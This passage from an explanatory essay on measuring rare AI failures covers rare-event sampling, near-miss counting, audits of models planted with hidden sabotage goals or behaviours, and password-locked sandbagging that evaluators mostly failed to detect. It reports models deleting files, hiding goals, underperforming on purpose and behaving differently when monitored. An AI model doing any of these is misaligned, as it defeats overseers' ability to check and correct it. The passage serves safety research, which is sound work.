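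Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Another model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For one of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimated chance was 19 percent. So even a very precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what happens when many people ask for the same thing in different words.

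The method needs access to the model's weights, and it can miss failures that the unsafe version rarely produces. The comparison with brute-force sampling left out requests that had produced no harmful reply in 10,000 attempts. Some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, which brute-force sampling could not check. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they do not need an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift their effort towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in a failure.

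These methods correct for how heavily they oversample, which ordinary red-teaming does not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure through red-teaming is different from estimating its probability. Anthropic advises caution about failure rates from its own searches because it was deliberately looking for interesting failures and often ended up with scenarios tailored to the models it was working with.

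### Counting near misses

A precursor is a milder or incomplete event that may lead to the harm. For example, an AI agent might try to delete a company's data and be stopped by a permission check. Such near misses are more common than the harm itself, so a developer can count them. The two rates are related by

rate of harm = rate of near misses × share of near misses that become harm

Suppose an agent has 200 near misses in 1 million tasks and the check stops them all. By the 3/n rule, the share that gets through could be as high as 3/200, or 1.5 percent. Multiplying this by 200 per million gives an upper bound of 3 harms per million tasks. The developer would have calculated the same bound from 1 million tasks without any harm, so counting near misses has added nothing so far.

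It becomes useful when the developer has separate evidence about the second step. If the developer attacks the permission check 10,000 times and it never fails, the upper bound on that share falls to 3 in 10,000, and the bound on harm falls to about one in 17 million. This assumes that the agent's real attempts are no more likely to get past the check than the developer's were.

The near misses must also have the same cause as the harm. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, but many of these cases were explained by "overeagerness", which included excessive role-playing. Training a model to be less eager could lower that rate without making deliberate sabotage less likely.

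Jones and colleagues suggest that, as an early warning after release, developers could estimate how likely each user prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour and track the highest probability so far. If it rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model is closer to failing, even if no user has seen a failure. Monitoring real prompts also makes the forecast depend less on the assumption that usage stays the same.

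### Planting flaws on purpose

Researchers can build models with a known flaw and see whether a test finds it. This is a form of known-groups validation, which checks whether a test separates groups known to differ.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and included two benign versions for comparison. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly.

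On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but this evidence was lost in its average scores and summary, which covered thousands of transcripts, many of them containing milder misbehaviour.

Catching three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent. The saboteurs also made no special effort to hide from the audit, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".

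*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample and made the flaws harder to find. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and each trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then had up to ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

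The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The hardest models to audit had learned it from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Success on these models averaged 22.2 percent across all the tools. Every model in the study had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model.

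Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a more natural flaw. They gave a model a strong goal of helping people and knowledge of how monitoring works, but no examples of cheating. They then rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful. Across three tasks, the gap between how often it obeyed with and without monitoring grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. Most of the standard safety benchmarks they ran did not detect the flaw.

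Known-groups validation can also test a grading rubric. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes five models built to respond in particular ways, including one that flattered users and one that only refused. The rubric ranked them as expected in 13 of 16 comparisons. The model that only refused scored lowest of the five on handling safety well, because the rubric was meant to reward warm, careful replies over cold refusals.

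### Tests that can only rule harm out

Tests of dangerous abilities can work without any correlation between scores and harm. If a model needs a certain ability to cause the harm, and any model with that ability would pass the test, then a model that fails the test can't cause the harm.

For example, guiding a beginner through building a virus requires solving problems that come up in the laboratory, so a model that can't answer simple questions about failed experiments couldn't do it. But a model that answers them all might still be little help, as the biology trial in Boston suggested. The developer can therefore use a low score to rule out this harm, while a high score mainly means that the test can no longer rule it out.

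A test of whether a model can help someone cause such harm needs a different kind of validation. It would not count against the test if twenty models passed, showing they had the ability, and never harmed anyone, but a single model that failed and then gave someone the crucial help would refute it. Developers can look for errors before that happens by giving the test to models they know have the ability and checking that they pass.

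Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and models without the ability always fail the test. If 95 percent of models with the ability would pass, a failed test lowers the chance to about 0.3 percent. If half would pass, a failed test lowers it only to 2.6 percent.

A capable model can fail a test because the testers did not get its best performance. A determined user may write better prompts, try more often or give the model better tools than the testers did. The harm may also not require the ability being tested. A model that can't solve laboratory problems could still help someone find and deceive an expert who can.

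A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still worse than guessing.

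Training worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which made it hard to tell the two groups apart. But a developer doesn't need to know why a model did badly before, because the argument for ruling out harm depends only on what the model can do.

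This remedy has limits. Training on other tasks did not work, so the testers need a correct answer to the kind of problem they are testing. They may struggle to supply one if the model knows more than they do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag to pursue goals of their own.

### Checking the substitutes on common harms

All these substitutes are also proxies, and nobody has validated them for the harms that matter most. Jones and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with failures in a billion real conversations, and an audit that catches planted sabotage may miss sabotage that arises on its own. A developer could replace one unvalidated number with another that only looks more rigorous.

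Researchers can first test the methods on harms that are mild and common enough to count. For example, OpenAI's grader flagged 15.9 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for violent wrongdoing. A researcher could take 1,000 of the roughly 700,000 conversations in that study, with an 85 percent chance that none would contain a flagged reply. The researcher could forecast the rate from those 1,000, then count the flagged replies in the rest to check the forecast. Researchers could test stratified sampling the same way.

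In a check of this kind, deployment simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. If a forecast of one severe harm per 10 million conversations were too low by the same factor, a billion conversations would produce about 2,100 cases instead of the predicted 100.

These checks do not extend to very rare behaviours. The rarest of the 20 behaviours in the figures from Williams and colleagues occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 replies, which is 220 times the rate of one in 10 million. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for the four behaviours that occurred more than 200 times per 100,000 replies, and 1.5 for the five that occurred fewer than 10 times. Those groups are too small to show that forecasts get worse as behaviours become rarer, and chance affects small counts more.

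Severe harms may also have different causes from mild ones. Ordinary users come across facts the model has invented by accident, but someone who wants a weapon deliberately tries to make the model fail. A model may also be more likely to detect that an extreme scenario is a test and behave differently. Developers have good reason not to trust a method for rare harms if it fails on common ones, but a method that works on common harms may still fail on rare ones.

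The comparison is more useful when the common harm resembles the rare one. A developer who wants to forecast how often a model will help with chemical weapons could first test the method on requests to make illegal drugs. In both cases, people know they are asking for something forbidden, and some of the same safeguards may apply. An accurate forecast for drug requests would be better evidence than an accurate forecast of how often the model invents facts, though people trying to make a weapon might be more persistent or have more expertise.
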